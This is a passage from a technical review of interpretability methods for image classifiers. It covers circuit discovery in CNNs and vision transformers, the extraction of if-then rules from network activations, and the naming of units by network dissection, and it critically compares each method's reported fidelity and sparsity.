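*Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) showed that a path can preserve the answer even if the network did not originally use that path. Suppose a unit computes A minus B and replaces negative results with zero. If A is 1 and B is 2, the unit is inactive. If the search removes B, the unit's activation rises to 1, and the unit may now support the class. The pruned network can then give the right answer with the help of a unit that contributed nothing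 before.

Khakzar and colleagues wrote a search that deliberately looks for such paths in VGG-16. When it had removed 90% of the neurons, about 69% of those left had been inactive in the original network. With the gates of Wang and colleagues, the share was about 8%, but only if every gate started at 1. Random starting values led to selections further from the originally active units. Sufficiency after pruning is therefore weak evidence about the original computation unless the experimenter also checks that the surviving units behave as they did before.

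Khakzar and colleagues instead estimate each neuron's contribution to the output from activations and gradients, and keep the neurons that contribute most. An inactive neuron always gets a contribution of zero, so it never enters the path, and the method cannot detect cases where a neuron's inactivity matters. The method also does not require the selected path to reproduce the output on its own.

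*Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) traces circuits for groups of pictures, automating a search that people had done by hand. Earlier researchers had found a car detector in InceptionV1, a convolutional network, and followed its largest weights back to detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies. The automated method scores each pair of units in neighbouring layers by the first unit's activation multiplied by its estimated influence on the second, averaged over the pictures. It picks a fixed number of units per layer, then sweeps back and forth through the layers, reselecting the units with the strongest links to the rest of the circuit until the selection stops changing. From 100 pictures of cars, it recovered all the units in the circuit found by hand and added several more that respond to cars.

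They then tested whether a network needs such circuits. They made pictures combining two objects, such as a tabby cat and pyjamas, and trained InceptionV1 to name the combination. When they blocked the signal between the first two layers of the "tabby" circuit, accuracy fell on the classes that include a tabby and rose slightly on the others. When they blocked the "sports car" circuit, pictures combining a sports car and a loafer were about equally likely to get any of the labels that include a loafer. Blocking the units with the largest weights had almost no effect, which agrees with the earlier finding that large weights are a poor guide to what a network uses.

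This is good evidence that the circuits are necessary and specific, because the test included pictures without the object. But the network had learned classes built from separable objects, which may have made separate circuits more likely. Rajaram and colleagues also did not try to find circuits that account for most of a network's behaviour, so their experiments do not show whether a small circuit is sufficient for recognising a class.

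### Vi-CD: connections in a vision transformer

*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question in vision transformers with Vi-CD, a method adapted from one for language models. Each block of a transformer contains several attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. Each of these components adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which later components take as their input. A component's input is therefore a sum with one term for every earlier component. Vi-CD treats each term as a connection that an experimenter can change without changing the others.

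Vi-CD reduces the number of connections by treating the heads in a block as a single receiver, although each head still sends its output separately. ViT-B has 12 blocks with 12 heads each, so this scheme gives about 2,000 connections.

To cut a connection, the experimenter has to put something in its place. Żukowska and colleagues use pairs of pictures. The clean picture $x$ shows the object, for example a zebra. In the corrupted picture $\tilde x$, software has cut out the zebra and painted plausible background over the gap. The network processes both, and the input to component $v$ becomes

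$$\text{in}_v = \sum_{u} \Big( i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1 - i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde x) \Big)$$

where $r_u$ is the output of an earlier component $u$, and $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the connection from $u$ to $v$ belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. If the circuit contains every connection, the network processes the zebra picture as usual. If it contains none, the network processes only the background. For this to test a whole circuit, $r_u(x)$ must be what $u$ computes after its own inputs have been patched. Otherwise, the connections into the logits would carry the full answer however many earlier ones were cut.

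The search starts with all the connections and tries cutting them one at a time. If a cut changes the target class's logit by less than a threshold, the connection stays cut, and the search tries the next one in the reduced network. If two connections carry the same signal, the search keeps one of them, and the order determines which. Many small losses could add up, so Żukowska and colleagues choose thresholds that let the final circuit keep more than 80% of the original performance. They judge the circuit by accuracy instead of by the logit used in the search.

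The experiments used 128 pictures per class, all of which the full network classified correctly. In ViT-B, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections had near-perfect accuracy on their class. The strongest alternative method, which estimates the importance of connections from gradients, needed about ten times as many connections for similar accuracy. Circuits of random connections did far worse. The result was similar in OpenCLIP, a transformer trained to match pictures with captions.

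This is the best evidence so far that the route to a class can be sparse in a transformer. But 10% of the connections is still about 200, and each carries a vector of 768 numbers for every token. A circuit can also include an entire MLP, with thousands of neurons. The circuit shows which large components pass information to each other, but not how few units inside them the decision depends on. Żukowska and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of analysis to find out.

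The circuit also does not work alone, because the connections outside it still supply everything the network can extract from the background. This approach avoids much of the disruption that zeroing can cause, and Żukowska and colleagues chose it partly to keep background cues out of the circuit. But it also means Vi-CD would miss a fault such as recognising snorkels by the water around them. The water is in both pictures, so the connections that carry it can be cut without affecting the result.

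A further experiment tests whether OpenCLIP depends on its circuits. If someone writes the word "orange" across a photograph of something else, the network often labels the photograph "orange". Żukowska and colleagues found circuits for 13 such words, then removed the direction associated with the text from the outputs of the components in each circuit. With large text, this lowered the share of successful attacks from 39.1% to 2.8%. They had chosen the strength of the intervention to cut successful attacks by about 90%, so the drop in accuracy on ordinary pictures, from 57.0% to 55.8%, is more informative. Intervening on the same number of random connections reduced successful attacks much less, with a similar loss of accuracy. Because the intervention changes the output of whole components, it is better evidence about those components than about particular connections.

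### Do similar classes share circuits?

Żukowska and colleagues compare two circuits by dividing the number of connections the circuits share by the number that appear in either (the Jaccard similarity). The circuit for the Pembroke corgi was much more similar to the circuit for the Cardigan corgi than to those for revolvers or tench. The circuit for revolvers was most similar to those for rifles and assault rifles. The network therefore seems to reuse connections for classes that look alike, and a list of the connections used for one breed of corgi would do little to explain how the network distinguishes it from the other.

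Repeated searches for the same class also gave different circuits. Żukowska and colleagues ran 20 searches per class, each with a new sample of 128 pictures, and found similarities of about 0.6 to 0.8 between the resulting circuits. At those similarities, two circuits with 100 connections each would share about 75 to 89 of them. Connections that start at attention heads were the least stable.

Żukowska and colleagues think this variation reflects redundancy, with several overlapping circuits able to do the same work, so that each search finds only one of the possible circuits. This is plausible, given how often units can replace each other. But the circuits became more consistent as the number of pictures per search rose from 8 to 128, so some of the variation may be sampling error, with connections near the threshold falling above it in some samples and below it in others. To separate the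 two explanations, one could take connections that appear in only one of two circuits and check whether they can replace each other in the network.

### Certifying which units belong

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) treats this instability as a fault to remove. Most of its image experiments concern circuits of units. An ordinary search scores each channel of a ResNet by its average relevance to the class over a set of pictures and keeps the top fraction in each layer. If many of the pictures of digital watches also show a wrist, a channel for wrists may score high enough to be kept, but changing a few of the pictures might exclude it.

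Their remedy is to repeat the search many times on random parts of the set. Starting with 50 pictures of a class, they delete each with a probability of 60%, which leaves about 20, and run the search on the rest. They do this 1,000 times and count how often each channel is selected. Let $p_u$ be the probability that the search selects channel $u$ on a random part of the set. The channel is then

- in the circuit if $p_u > 0.95$,
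- out of the circuit if $p_u < 0.05$,
- undecided otherwise, in which case the final circuit leaves it out.

Since 1,000 runs give only an estimate of $p_u$, they apply a statistical test that accounts for the large number of channels. The chance of even one wrong decision is at most 0.1%.

The guarantee follows from the deletions. Suppose someone replaces one of the 50 pictures. In 60% of the random parts, that picture is missing, so the replacement makes no difference. It can only affect the other 40%, and so $p_u$ can change by at most 0.4. A channel with $p_u$ above 0.95 therefore stays above 0.55, and most runs will still select it. More generally, with a threshold of $\tau$ and a deletion probability of $p_{\text{del}}$, the guarantee holds for up to

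$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

changes to the set, where each change adds, deletes or replaces one picture. With the settings above, $r$ is 1.

This guarantee is modest because it covers only one change in a set of 50. It is also slightly weaker than the theorem suggests. According to the theorem, a channel that is "in" will stay "in", but the proof shows only that it will still be selected more often than not. With $p_u$ at 0.6, for example, the channel would become undecided. Covering more changes requires more pictures. With 1,000 per class, Anani and colleagues could allow for 59 changes and still get more accurate circuits than the ordinary search.

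The circuits are much more stable than this guarantee requires. Repeating the whole procedure on the same pictures with different random deletions produced circuits with an average similarity of 0.97. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.6 to 0.8 for Vi-CD, because each Vi-CD search used new pictures.

Anani and colleagues tested each circuit by zeroing all the other channels after each of the network's four main stages and measuring accuracy on pictures of the circuit's own class. The table shows their results for a ResNet-101 and 100 ImageNet classes (six for the unusual settings), using the circuit size that gave the highest accuracy in each case.

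| Test pictures | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit | Channels in ordinary circuit | Channels in certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
| Unusual settings, poses or weather (OOD-CV) | 20% | 73% | 93% | 40% | 27% |
| Blurred (ImageNet-C) | 57% | 72% | 92% | 70% | 42% |
| Chosen because they fool classifiers (ImageNet-A) | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34% |
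| Objects outside the 1,000 classes (ImageNet-O) | 81% | 93% | 98% | 70% | 42% |

The certified circuits are smaller and score higher in every row. Averaging over many runs explains only part of this, since a simple majority vote over the same 1,000 runs helped less. Certification made little difference in ViT-B/16, where the two kinds of circuit differed in accuracy by at most about two points.

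These circuits are still too large to read as a list. The ResNet-101 has 3,840 channels at the four points where the experimenters intervened, so a third of them would be about 1,300. The experimenters found and tested the circuits on the same 50 ImageNet pictures per class, although the other four rows use new pictures.

### Why a part of the network can beat the whole

Oddly, the circuits do better than the full network. As Anani and colleagues added channels, accuracy rose, peaked at an intermediate circuit size, and then fell. They explain that a very small circuit lacks channels needed to recognize the class, while a large one includes channels that support rival classes or respond to misleading cues.

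The two-class heron network also gives heron a wider margin over goose with only unit 1 working than with all four, because units 3 and 4 favour goose. Leaving those two out would give the highest score on herons.

The network needs units other than unit 1 to recognise a goose. Suppose a photograph of a goose gives the four units activations of 1, 2, 3 and 0.5. The full network outputs "goose", by 6.7 to 4.7. With only unit 1 working, it outputs "heron", by 2 to 1.5, and it will do the same for any picture that activates unit 1. This circuit would score 100% on herons but could not tell them from geese.

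Anani and colleagues' measure cannot detect this problem because it includes no pictures of other classes. A circuit that always predicted its own class would get a perfect score. The last row of the table suggests that something like this happens. The objects in ImageNet-O belong to none of the 1,000 classes, so no prediction is correct, and the circuit's score of 98% means that it nearly always predicts its class when the object is absent. The full network makes this error too, but less often, at 81%.

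The scores also show that a certified circuit can behave very differently from the network. On the pictures chosen to fool classifiers, the network is right 7% of the time and the certified circuit 94%, so the two must disagree on at least 87% of the pictures. The circuit's fidelity there is therefore at most 13%. A circuit that corrects the network's mistakes doesn't explain why the network made them, even if it captures the concept better, as Anani and colleagues infer from the improvement.

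Vi-CD's single-class circuits have a similar weakness, because Żukowska and colleagues also tested them only on pictures of their own class. Their definition of a faithful circuit limits how much worse than the full network the circuit can perform, but not how much better. A circuit is less likely to pass trivially here, because without it the network processes a picture with the object removed, so the circuit has to carry enough information to change the answer. Random circuits of the same size mostly fail to do so. But the search keeps connections for their effect on one class's logit and does not select for those that would help a rival class. Nobody has shown, for example, that the circuit for the Pembroke corgi rejects a Cardigan corgi.

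One experiment by Żukowska and colleagues is a partial check. They merged the circuits for two classes and tested the result on pictures of both, so each class supplied negative examples for the other. The merged circuits could tell the two classes apart without further training. However, the test used ten classes that look very different, such as churches, parachutes and tench. It also used the two circuits together, so it does not show how well either would do alone.

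Andrade and Konkle (2025), in *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, designed a stricter test for AlexNet. They removed connections that contributed little to one class's logit, then compared the resulting logit with the original network's logits for the other 999 classes. They also subtracted false alarms from the score. The only adjustment they allowed was a constant added to the class's logit.

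On new pictures, the circuits scored 47.5% on average, compared with 52.3% for the full network, and needed roughly half of its connections. (Andrade and Konkle give the average sparsity as 45.3%, which could be the share removed or the share kept.) Most pairs of classes had very similar circuits, though some were largely separate. AlexNet's connections are single weights, so needing roughly half of them does not contradict the much smaller fraction in ViT-B, where a connection joins two large components. But the only one of these searches that counted false alarms against unweakened rivals also found that a class needs a large part of the network.

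## How are unit activations turned into if-then rules?

If-then rules combine statements that are either true or false, but a classifier weighs its units' activations, which are numbers. To extract rules, researchers therefore turn units into predicates, such as "unit 1's activation exceeds 2", and look for combinations of predicates that match the network's outputs. Most work with a single late layer to avoid analyzing the large circuits that feed into it, so the resulting rules don't explain how the network computes those activations.

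### From activations to a table of true and false

The methods differ in detail but mostly follow the same steps:

1. Choose a layer, usually the last convolutional layer or the features that enter the final classifier.
2. Reduce each unit to one number per picture.
3. Set a threshold for each unit, so that its predicate is true when the number exceeds the threshold.
4. Run many pictures through the network and record in a table which predicates are true for each one, along with the network's answer.
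5. Learn a set of rules that predicts the answer from the predicates.

A convolutional filter produces a whole map of activations, which must be reduced to one number before a rule can use it. Some researchers average the map, while others take its norm, the square root of the sum of the squared values. Suppose a map has 14 by 14 positions. A faint response of 1 at every position has a norm of 14, and so does a single response of 14 surrounded by zeros, but their averages are 1 and about 0.07. A filter that detects a small object may therefore count as active under the norm and inactive under the average. With either method, the rule cannot refer to where in the picture the filter responded.

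Thresholds discard more information. The two-class heron network outputs "heron" when $z_1 > 1.6\,z_3 + 0.4\,z_4$. Suppose the predicates are "unit 1 exceeds 2" and "unit 3 exceeds 1.5". In the original photograph, units 1, 3 and 4 have activations of 3, 1 and 0.5, and the network outputs "heron". In a second photograph, they have activations of 2.2, 1.4 and 0.5, and the network outputs "goose", because unit 1 would have to exceed 2.44 for "heron". The first predicate is true and the second is false in both photographs, so any rule over these two predicates gives both the same answer and disagrees with the network on one of them.

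A better rule learner can't fix this, because the two photographs have the same values in the table it learns from. Using several thresholds per unit would help but would make the rules longer. The oblique trees described earlier keep the exact activations by testing weighted sums of them, but these tests are harder to read than yes-or-no conditions.

### From the 1990s to ERIC

Researchers have extracted rules from neural networks since the early 1990s. *NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) cites a 1995 survey that divides the methods into three kinds. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a closed box and fit rules to its inputs and outputs. Decompositional methods extract rules from particular parts of the network, and eclectic methods combine the two.

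Early decompositional methods grouped similar activations of hidden neurons, wrote rules for one layer at a time, and then rewrote those rules in terms of the network's inputs. Geng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks*, note that these methods were designed for small datasets such as Iris, which has four measurements per flower. The number of possible conditions grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values. Even if a search through those conditions could finish, readers would learn very little from a rule about the brightness of individual pixels.

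ERIC, a method that Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi published in 2021, uses rules about convolutional filters instead of pixels. An algorithm similar to a decision tree extracts the rules, and people then label the filters by hand.

The same three researchers describe a simple version of the procedure in another paper, *Elite BackProp*. They average each filter's map in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16. A filter counts as active if its average exceeds $\mu + \sigma$, where $\mu$ is the filter's mean over all pictures and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. They then train a decision tree to predict the network's answer from which filters are active. Each path through the tree is a rule. One extracted rule has the form "if filters A and C are active and filter B is not, the picture shows a highway".

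### Rules with exceptions

NeSyFOLD also uses the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16, but differs from ERIC in how it learns the rules. It reduces each filter's map to its norm and sets the threshold at

$$\theta = 0.6\,\mu + 0.7\,\sigma$$

where the two constants are settings that Padalkar and colleagues chose. If a filter has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, this puts the threshold at 1.9, whereas $\mu + \sigma$ would put it at 3. A value of 2.5 is active by the first standard and inactive by the second. Both thresholds depend only on how the filter's values are distributed. Neither marks a point at which the later layers change their answer, and, as the heron network shows, there may be no such fixed point.

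The program FOLD-SE-M then learns default rules, which hold unless an exception applies. For example, something flies if it is a bird, unless it is a penguin. To learn a rule for bathrooms, the program adds conditions that cover many pictures of bathrooms and few of anything else. If the rule still covers some other pictures, the program swaps the roles of the bathroom pictures and those other pictures to learn a rule for the exceptions, which may have exceptions of their own. One setting limits the ratio of false alarms to correct matches for the main part of a rule, and another sets the minimum number of training pictures a rule must cover.

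Padalkar and colleagues illustrate the format with a rule that assigns a picture to class 2 if filter 54 is active, filter 3 is not, and exception 1 does not apply. A separate rule defines exception 1. With names in place of the class and filter numbers, the main rule might become "bathroom, if there is a bathtub and no bed, unless exception 1 applies".

The finished rules form an ordered list, and the program uses the first one that applies. Every rule after the first therefore has the unstated condition that no rule above it applies. A reader who looks only at the fifth rule may misunderstand when the program would use it.

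Padalkar and colleagues tested the rules by using them in place of all the layers after the last convolutional layer. They used groups of indoor scenes and a set of 43 German traffic signs, and repeated each experiment five times. They measured the size of a rule set by the total number of conditions in its rules.

| Classes | Network's accuracy | NeSyFOLD's accuracy | NeSyFOLD's fidelity | NeSyFOLD's size | ERIC's fidelity | ERIC's size |
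|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rooms | 97% | 92% | 93% | 28 | 89% | 52 |
| 3 rooms | 94% | 84% | 85% | 49 | 82% | 118 |
| 5 rooms | 85% | 64% | 67% | 131 | 65% | 171 |
| 10 rooms | 70% | 42% | 46% | 131 | 39% | 208 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 75% | 75% | 418 | 73% | 626 |

With two classes, the rules are short and usually agree with the network, but with ten they disagree with it on more than half of the pictures. Padalkar and colleagues explain that more classes require more filters, so the thresholds discard more information. The ten-room result may also be worse because they built the rules using only the 10% of pictures in each class on which the network was most confident. Those rules may not match how the network behaves when it is less confident.

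Similar classes are also harder to capture in rules, even when the number of classes is the same. For desert roads, forest roads and streets, fidelity was 94% with 26 conditions. For desert roads, driveways and highways, which look more alike, it was 83% with 60 conditions. The network probably has to tell similar classes apart by small differences in activation, which a threshold removes.

NeSyFOLD's rules are clearly shorter than ERIC's. The differences in fidelity are less certain, because some are no larger than the variation between runs. ERIC's code is proprietary, so Padalkar and colleagues could not run both methods on the same networks and took ERIC's figures from the original papers.

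### Training a network to have shorter rules

Long rules may result from redundancy in the network. If several filters respond to trees, the rule learner may use one of them in one rule and another in the next. Kasioumis and colleagues designed Elite BackProp to discourage this redundancy during training.

For each class, the training procedure keeps a running total of every filter's activation on pictures of that class. The $K$ filters with the highest totals form the class's elite. When any other filter responds to a picture of the class, the procedure adds a penalty to the training loss. Let $A_{ij}$ be the activation of filter $j$ on picture $i$, which belongs to class $c$. Let $D_j^c$ be the filter's running total for that class, $E_c$ the elite, and $D_{(K)}^c$ the lowest total in the elite. The penalty for the picture is

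$$R_i = \sum_{j \notin E_c} \frac{D_j^c}{D_{(K)}^c}\, A_{ij}$$

Suppose $K = 2$ and four filters have totals of 100, 80, 60 and 8 for the class "street". The first two form the elite and are not penalized. The penalty multiplies the third filter's activation by 0.75 and the fourth's by 0.1, so it is strongest for filters whose totals fall just short of the elite. A filter can belong to the elite of several classes, so the network can use a single tree filter for forest roads, highways and streets.

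Kasioumis and colleagues compared decision trees extracted with and without this penalty. They used two datasets, one with three kinds of road scene and the other with six kinds of animal.

| Dataset | Training | Network's accuracy | Rules' accuracy | Fidelity | Different filters used | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | Ordinary | 87.5% | 79.0% | 82.4% | 44 | 56 |
| Roads | Elite BackProp | 89.5% | 84.5% | 89.9% | 12 | 36 |
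| Animals | Ordinary | 86.5% | 57.2% | 57.7% | 54 | 63 |
| Animals | Elite BackProp | 89.2% | 71.5% | 72.7% | 26 | 32 |

The rules became shorter and more faithful, and the network lost no accuracy. Making filters respond rarely does not seem to be enough to produce this improvement. On the road scenes, Kasioumis and colleagues also tried a penalty that keeps the filters' average activity low regardless of class. The activations were almost as sparse, but the extracted rules used 19 filters and had a fidelity of 84.4%.

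NeSyFOLD's rules also became shorter when Padalkar and colleagues retrained their networks with Elite BackProp. For three room types, the rules shrank from 49 conditions to 16 and used 10 filters on average, with 86% accuracy and 87% fidelity. A person could read a rule set of this size in a minute or two. For traffic signs, the number of conditions fell from 418 to 99 and fidelity rose to 85%, although it varied widely between runs. For ten room types, fidelity was still only 49% after retraining.

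As with the sparse final classifiers, these shorter rules describe the new network, not the original. The penalty also applies to a filter's activation rather than its influence, so a network could shrink the activation and enlarge the next layer's weights on it, leaving the filter's effect unchanged. Kasioumis and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend limiting those weights, although doing so made no significant difference in their preliminary tests.

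Even the best of these trees needs 36 rules for three kinds of road, an average of 12 per class. Any single picture satisfies only one rule, and because the trees were about six questions deep, its explanation has about six conditions at most. A description of a whole class has to include all of that class's rules.

### Combinations that recur in ImageNet

A complete rule set for 1,000 classes is much harder to produce, so some researchers look only for combinations of filters that are often active on images of a class. Meynen, Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas, in *Interpreting Deep Models by Explaining Their Predictions*, do this for a VGG-16 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

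One method first uses Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of a picture that matter for the network's answer, and cuts out the most important patches. For each patch, it lists the filters that respond most strongly there, together with the predicted class. It selects these filters by rank instead of by threshold, so a filter is listed only if it responds more strongly than most others. It then searches for combinations of filters that occur in more than half of a class's patches, and turns these into rules of the form "if these filters, then this class". To choose between rules, it multiplies the combination's frequency by the share of its occurrences that belong to the class.

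These rules need not be exclusive to one class. In ResNet-50, Siberian huskies, Alaskan malamutes, Eskimo dogs and Greater Swiss Mountain dogs share the combination of filters 1583 and 1634. This combination can narrow the answer to a few breeds but can't distinguish between them.

To check that the filters matter, Meynen and colleagues set each class's filters to zero and measured accuracy on that class. Removing about ten filters per class lowered average accuracy from 71.6% to 45.7% in VGG-16 and from 76.1% to 68.6% in ResNet-50. Removing ten random filters had almost no effect, so the chosen filters do contribute to their classes, but ResNet-50 keeps most of its accuracy without them. Removing only about five filters per class, chosen by an earlier method that Oramas helped to develop, lowered accuracy to 50.5% in VGG-16 and 69.7% in ResNet-50, so many of the ten may add little. The test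 also does not check whether the classification depends on the filters in combination, as the "and" in a rule implies.

### VisionLogic and its class rules

VisionLogic, by Geng and colleagues, attempts to cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The paper's two versions make different claims about the rules, but both turn the features that enter the final linear layer into predicates.

The later version bases its thresholds on the part a feature plays in the decision. As described earlier, it selects features for each picture by adding up contributions until the predicted class has the highest logit. For class $c$ and feature $j$, let $\mathcal{I}_{c,j}$ be the training pictures for which this procedure selected the feature with a positive activation. The threshold is the lowest activation among them:

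$$T_{c,j} = \min_{x \in \mathcal{I}_{c,j}} z_j(x)$$

If the procedure selected unit 1 for three heron pictures, with activations of 3, 2.4 and 2.1, the threshold would be 2.1, the lowest of the three. Features that can also be negative get a second predicate, which is true when the activation is negative enough. A feature can have different thresholds for different classes.

This kind of threshold is closer to the network's arithmetic than one based on means and standard deviations. But it depends on the lowest value, so one unusual picture can make the predicate true for almost every picture. This helps explain why predicates are often true for pictures where the procedure did not select their features.

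The first version, from March 2025, goes on to build rules for whole classes. Each picture provides a pattern of predicates. For a photograph of a jay, ResNet-50 gave

$$p_{669} \wedge p_{844} \wedge p_{489} \Rightarrow \text{jay}$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and each number identifies a feature. Other jays give other patterns, and the rule for the class joins them all with "or" ($\vee$):

$$(p_{669} \wedge p_{844} \wedge p_{489}) \vee (\dots) \vee (\dots) \vee \dots \Rightarrow \text{jay}$$

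Such a rule overfits when applied literally, meaning that it matches the training pictures too closely to work on new ones. Suppose a new photograph of a jay activates features 669 and 844 but not 489. If no training picture had a matching pattern, the rule fails, even though two of the three familiar predicates are true. Collecting more pictures helps only slowly, because even 20 predicates allow about a million combinations.

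Geng and colleagues therefore replaced exact matching with a ranking score. They rank the predicates within each class, score each class by which of its predicates are active in the picture, and choose the class with the highest score. This works on new pictures, but it makes the description much less like a rule, because a picture no longer passes or fails a condition for "jay". The classes are compared by score, much as in the network's own final layer, except that the inputs are now true or false.

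| Network | Possible predicates | Predicates per picture | Predicates per class | Fidelity | Accuracy of the rules | Accuracy of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 9.49 | 567.40 | 62.21% | 57.83% | 80.86% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 2,048 | 33.75 | 825.34 | 72.10% | 67.30% | 83.76% |
| ViT-B/16 | 1,536 | 42.63 | 1,077.11 | 70.46% | 64.95% | 81.07% |
| Swin-T | 1,536 | 53.58 | 1,226.54 | 69.67% | 64.56% | 81.47% |

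The rules agree with the network on 62% to 72% of pictures. Guessing among 1,000 classes would agree about 0.1% of the time, so the predicates preserve a lot of information. The correct class was among the five highest scores for 78% to 81% of the pictures. However, the rules' accuracy is 16 to 23 points lower than the network's, and they disagree with it too often to replace it when someone wants to know what it would do with a particular picture.

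ResNet-50 has the shortest explanations of single pictures, at about nine predicates each, and also the lowest fidelity. This may be because thresholds discard how strongly each unit activated, which leaves less evidence when there are few predicates. A short explanation therefore doesn't guarantee that the corresponding rules will predict the network's output well.

### Why short explanations do not add up to a short rule

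In ResNet-50, an average class involves about 60 times as many predicates as an average picture. In Swin-T, an average class involves about 80% of all predicates, so a list of a class's predicates shows very little about what distinguishes that class.

A class rule can be much longer than the explanation of a single picture because pictures of the same class differ. A jay in flight, a jay on a branch and a jay against snow may each need different predicates. If ten photographs each need three predicates and share none, the rule for their class needs 30. The length of the class rule depends on this variety at least as much as on the length of each picture's explanation.

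The figure of 567, like the per-class counts discussed earlier, includes predicates that appear in only a few pictures. A shorter list might cover most of the class, but anyone who proposes it as a rule would need to report its fidelity separately, because the figures in the table apply to the full description.

The later version of VisionLogic gives much smaller counts, but in ResNet-50 the median class still uses 7 times as many features as the median picture. In the other three networks, it uses about 19 to 32 times as many.

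In the later version, Geng and colleagues no longer use the selected features to classify pictures, only to explain the network's existing predictions. They test whether the predicates carry over to new pictures. Of the features selected for new pictures, between 98.6% and 99.5% already had a predicate for the picture's class, and more than 97% of those passed the old threshold. This is good evidence that each class's set of predicates is stable. It does not show that the predicates could identify the class, because many of them are true for most pictures of a class, and some features are used for hundreds of classes. One ConvNeXt feature was selected for at least 1% of the pictures in each of 534 classes.

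### NeuroLogic and later work

Chuqin Geng, the first author of VisionLogic, also led the work on a related method, NeuroLogic. It starts with neurons that behave consistently across a class. For example, it may mark a neuron as "on" for a class if at least 95% of the class's inputs activate it, and "off" if at least 95% leave it at zero. It ignores the other neurons. It then looks one layer back for the neurons that contribute most, on average, to the marked neurons. These earlier neurons become predicates, and the method learns a class rule over them from data.

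In image networks such as ResNet, NeuroLogic starts from the output layer. Geng, Xu and colleagues give the example of a rule that recognises a dog by its nose, legs and ears. They believe they were the first to explain a complex convolutional network with explicit rules over visual concepts, but ERIC and NeSyFOLD had already produced such rules for VGG-16, though for far fewer classes than ImageNet has.

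*NEUROLOGIC*, the version listed for the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, presents the method as an alternative to computationally intensive layer-by-layer extraction. In a later test, Geng, Xu and colleagues applied it to a language model with six transformer layers that sorts tweets into four emotions. They picked 15 predicates per class, recorded the patterns as an OR of ANDs and then shortened the result. Rules over the last layer were 80.58% accurate, almost the same as the model's 80.59%, but rules over the first layer were only 38.92% accurate.

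The last-layer result is impressive, but equal accuracy does not establish fidelity. The task also has only four classes, so the result does not show that the method would do as well on ImageNet.

The difference between layers suggests why rules work best near the output. Geng, Xu and colleagues measured how well each predicate separates one class from the others, and found that the separation improved with depth. By the last layer, the model has already mostly separated the emotions, so a few thresholds can recover its answer. Rules at that layer are accurate partly because they have little remaining computation to describe.

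Here too, explaining a class takes more than explaining one example. In the last layer, a pattern has four to six conditions on average, but each emotion needs 20 to 38 patterns. Geng, Xu and colleagues report that the highest-scoring pattern explains much of a class's accuracy, while the others handle unusual cases. If image classes behave similarly, a short rule might describe the typical heron fairly well but still fail on many photographs of herons.

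Other recent work tries to lose less information when applying thresholds. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe NeSyViT, a method that extracts rules from vision transformers using units whose values are nearly binary. A threshold discards very little from a unit that is almost always close to 0 or 1. But features in ordinary transformers vary continuously, so rules over nearly binary units do not directly describe an ordinary transformer.

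## Can the units in a rule be given names?

VisionLogic's rule for one photograph of a jay requires units 669, 844 and 489 all to be active. A reader can't learn anything about jays from this rule until someone finds out what activates those units. Researchers calculate fidelity from the units' activations, so a rule set could agree with the network on every picture even if all of its names were wrong.

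### Matching units with labelled regions

Bau and colleagues named their snow and mountain filters with a procedure called network dissection, which compares the areas where a filter responds and the areas where known things appear. They enlarge the filter's activation map to the size of the picture and find the level that its activations exceed at only 1% of positions across all pictures. The positions above that level are the filter's active region. A second network, trained to outline things in pictures, marks where each of 1,825 concepts appears. The concepts include objects, parts of objects, materials and colours.

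If $A$ is the set of active positions and $C$ is the set of positions that show a concept, the score for that concept is the intersection over union (IoU):

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|}$$

The filter takes the name of the concept with the highest score. When Bau and colleagues count matches, they leave out filters that score below 4%.

Suppose the pictures have 10,000 positions in total and a filter is active at 100 of them, 40 on airplanes and 60 on sky. If airplanes cover 150 positions, the filter's IoU with airplanes is 40 / (100 + 150 − 40), or 19%. If sky covers 1,000 positions, its IoU with sky is 60 / (100 + 1,000 − 60), or about 6%. The filter is therefore named "airplane", even though most of its active region is sky. Its IoU with sky is low because it is inactive across nearly all of the sky in the other pictures.

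In the last convolutional layer of their scene classifier, Bau and colleagues found filters that matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The network had learned only from scene labels, without labels for these concepts.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier version of the method and compares its labels with people's descriptions. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet, human raters accepted a description written by other people for 194 of the 256 units, so about a quarter had no agreed meaning. The automatic labels worked better in this layer than in earlier ones. For example, the method labelled one unit "crosswalk", while people described it as responding to horizontal lines. A unit also scores badly if its concept is missing from the method's list, even if people find its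 meaning clear.

### What a 9% match means

Unit 150 in Bau and colleagues' network matches "airplane" with an IoU of only 9.0%. The meaning of this score depends on how much of the pictures airplanes cover. The unit's active region covers 1% of all positions. If airplanes cover 0.1%, the IoU cannot exceed 10%, and a score of 9% means the unit responds to about nine-tenths of the airplane area. If airplanes cover 1%, the same score means it responds to only about a sixth. In both cases, most of the active region is not on airplanes.

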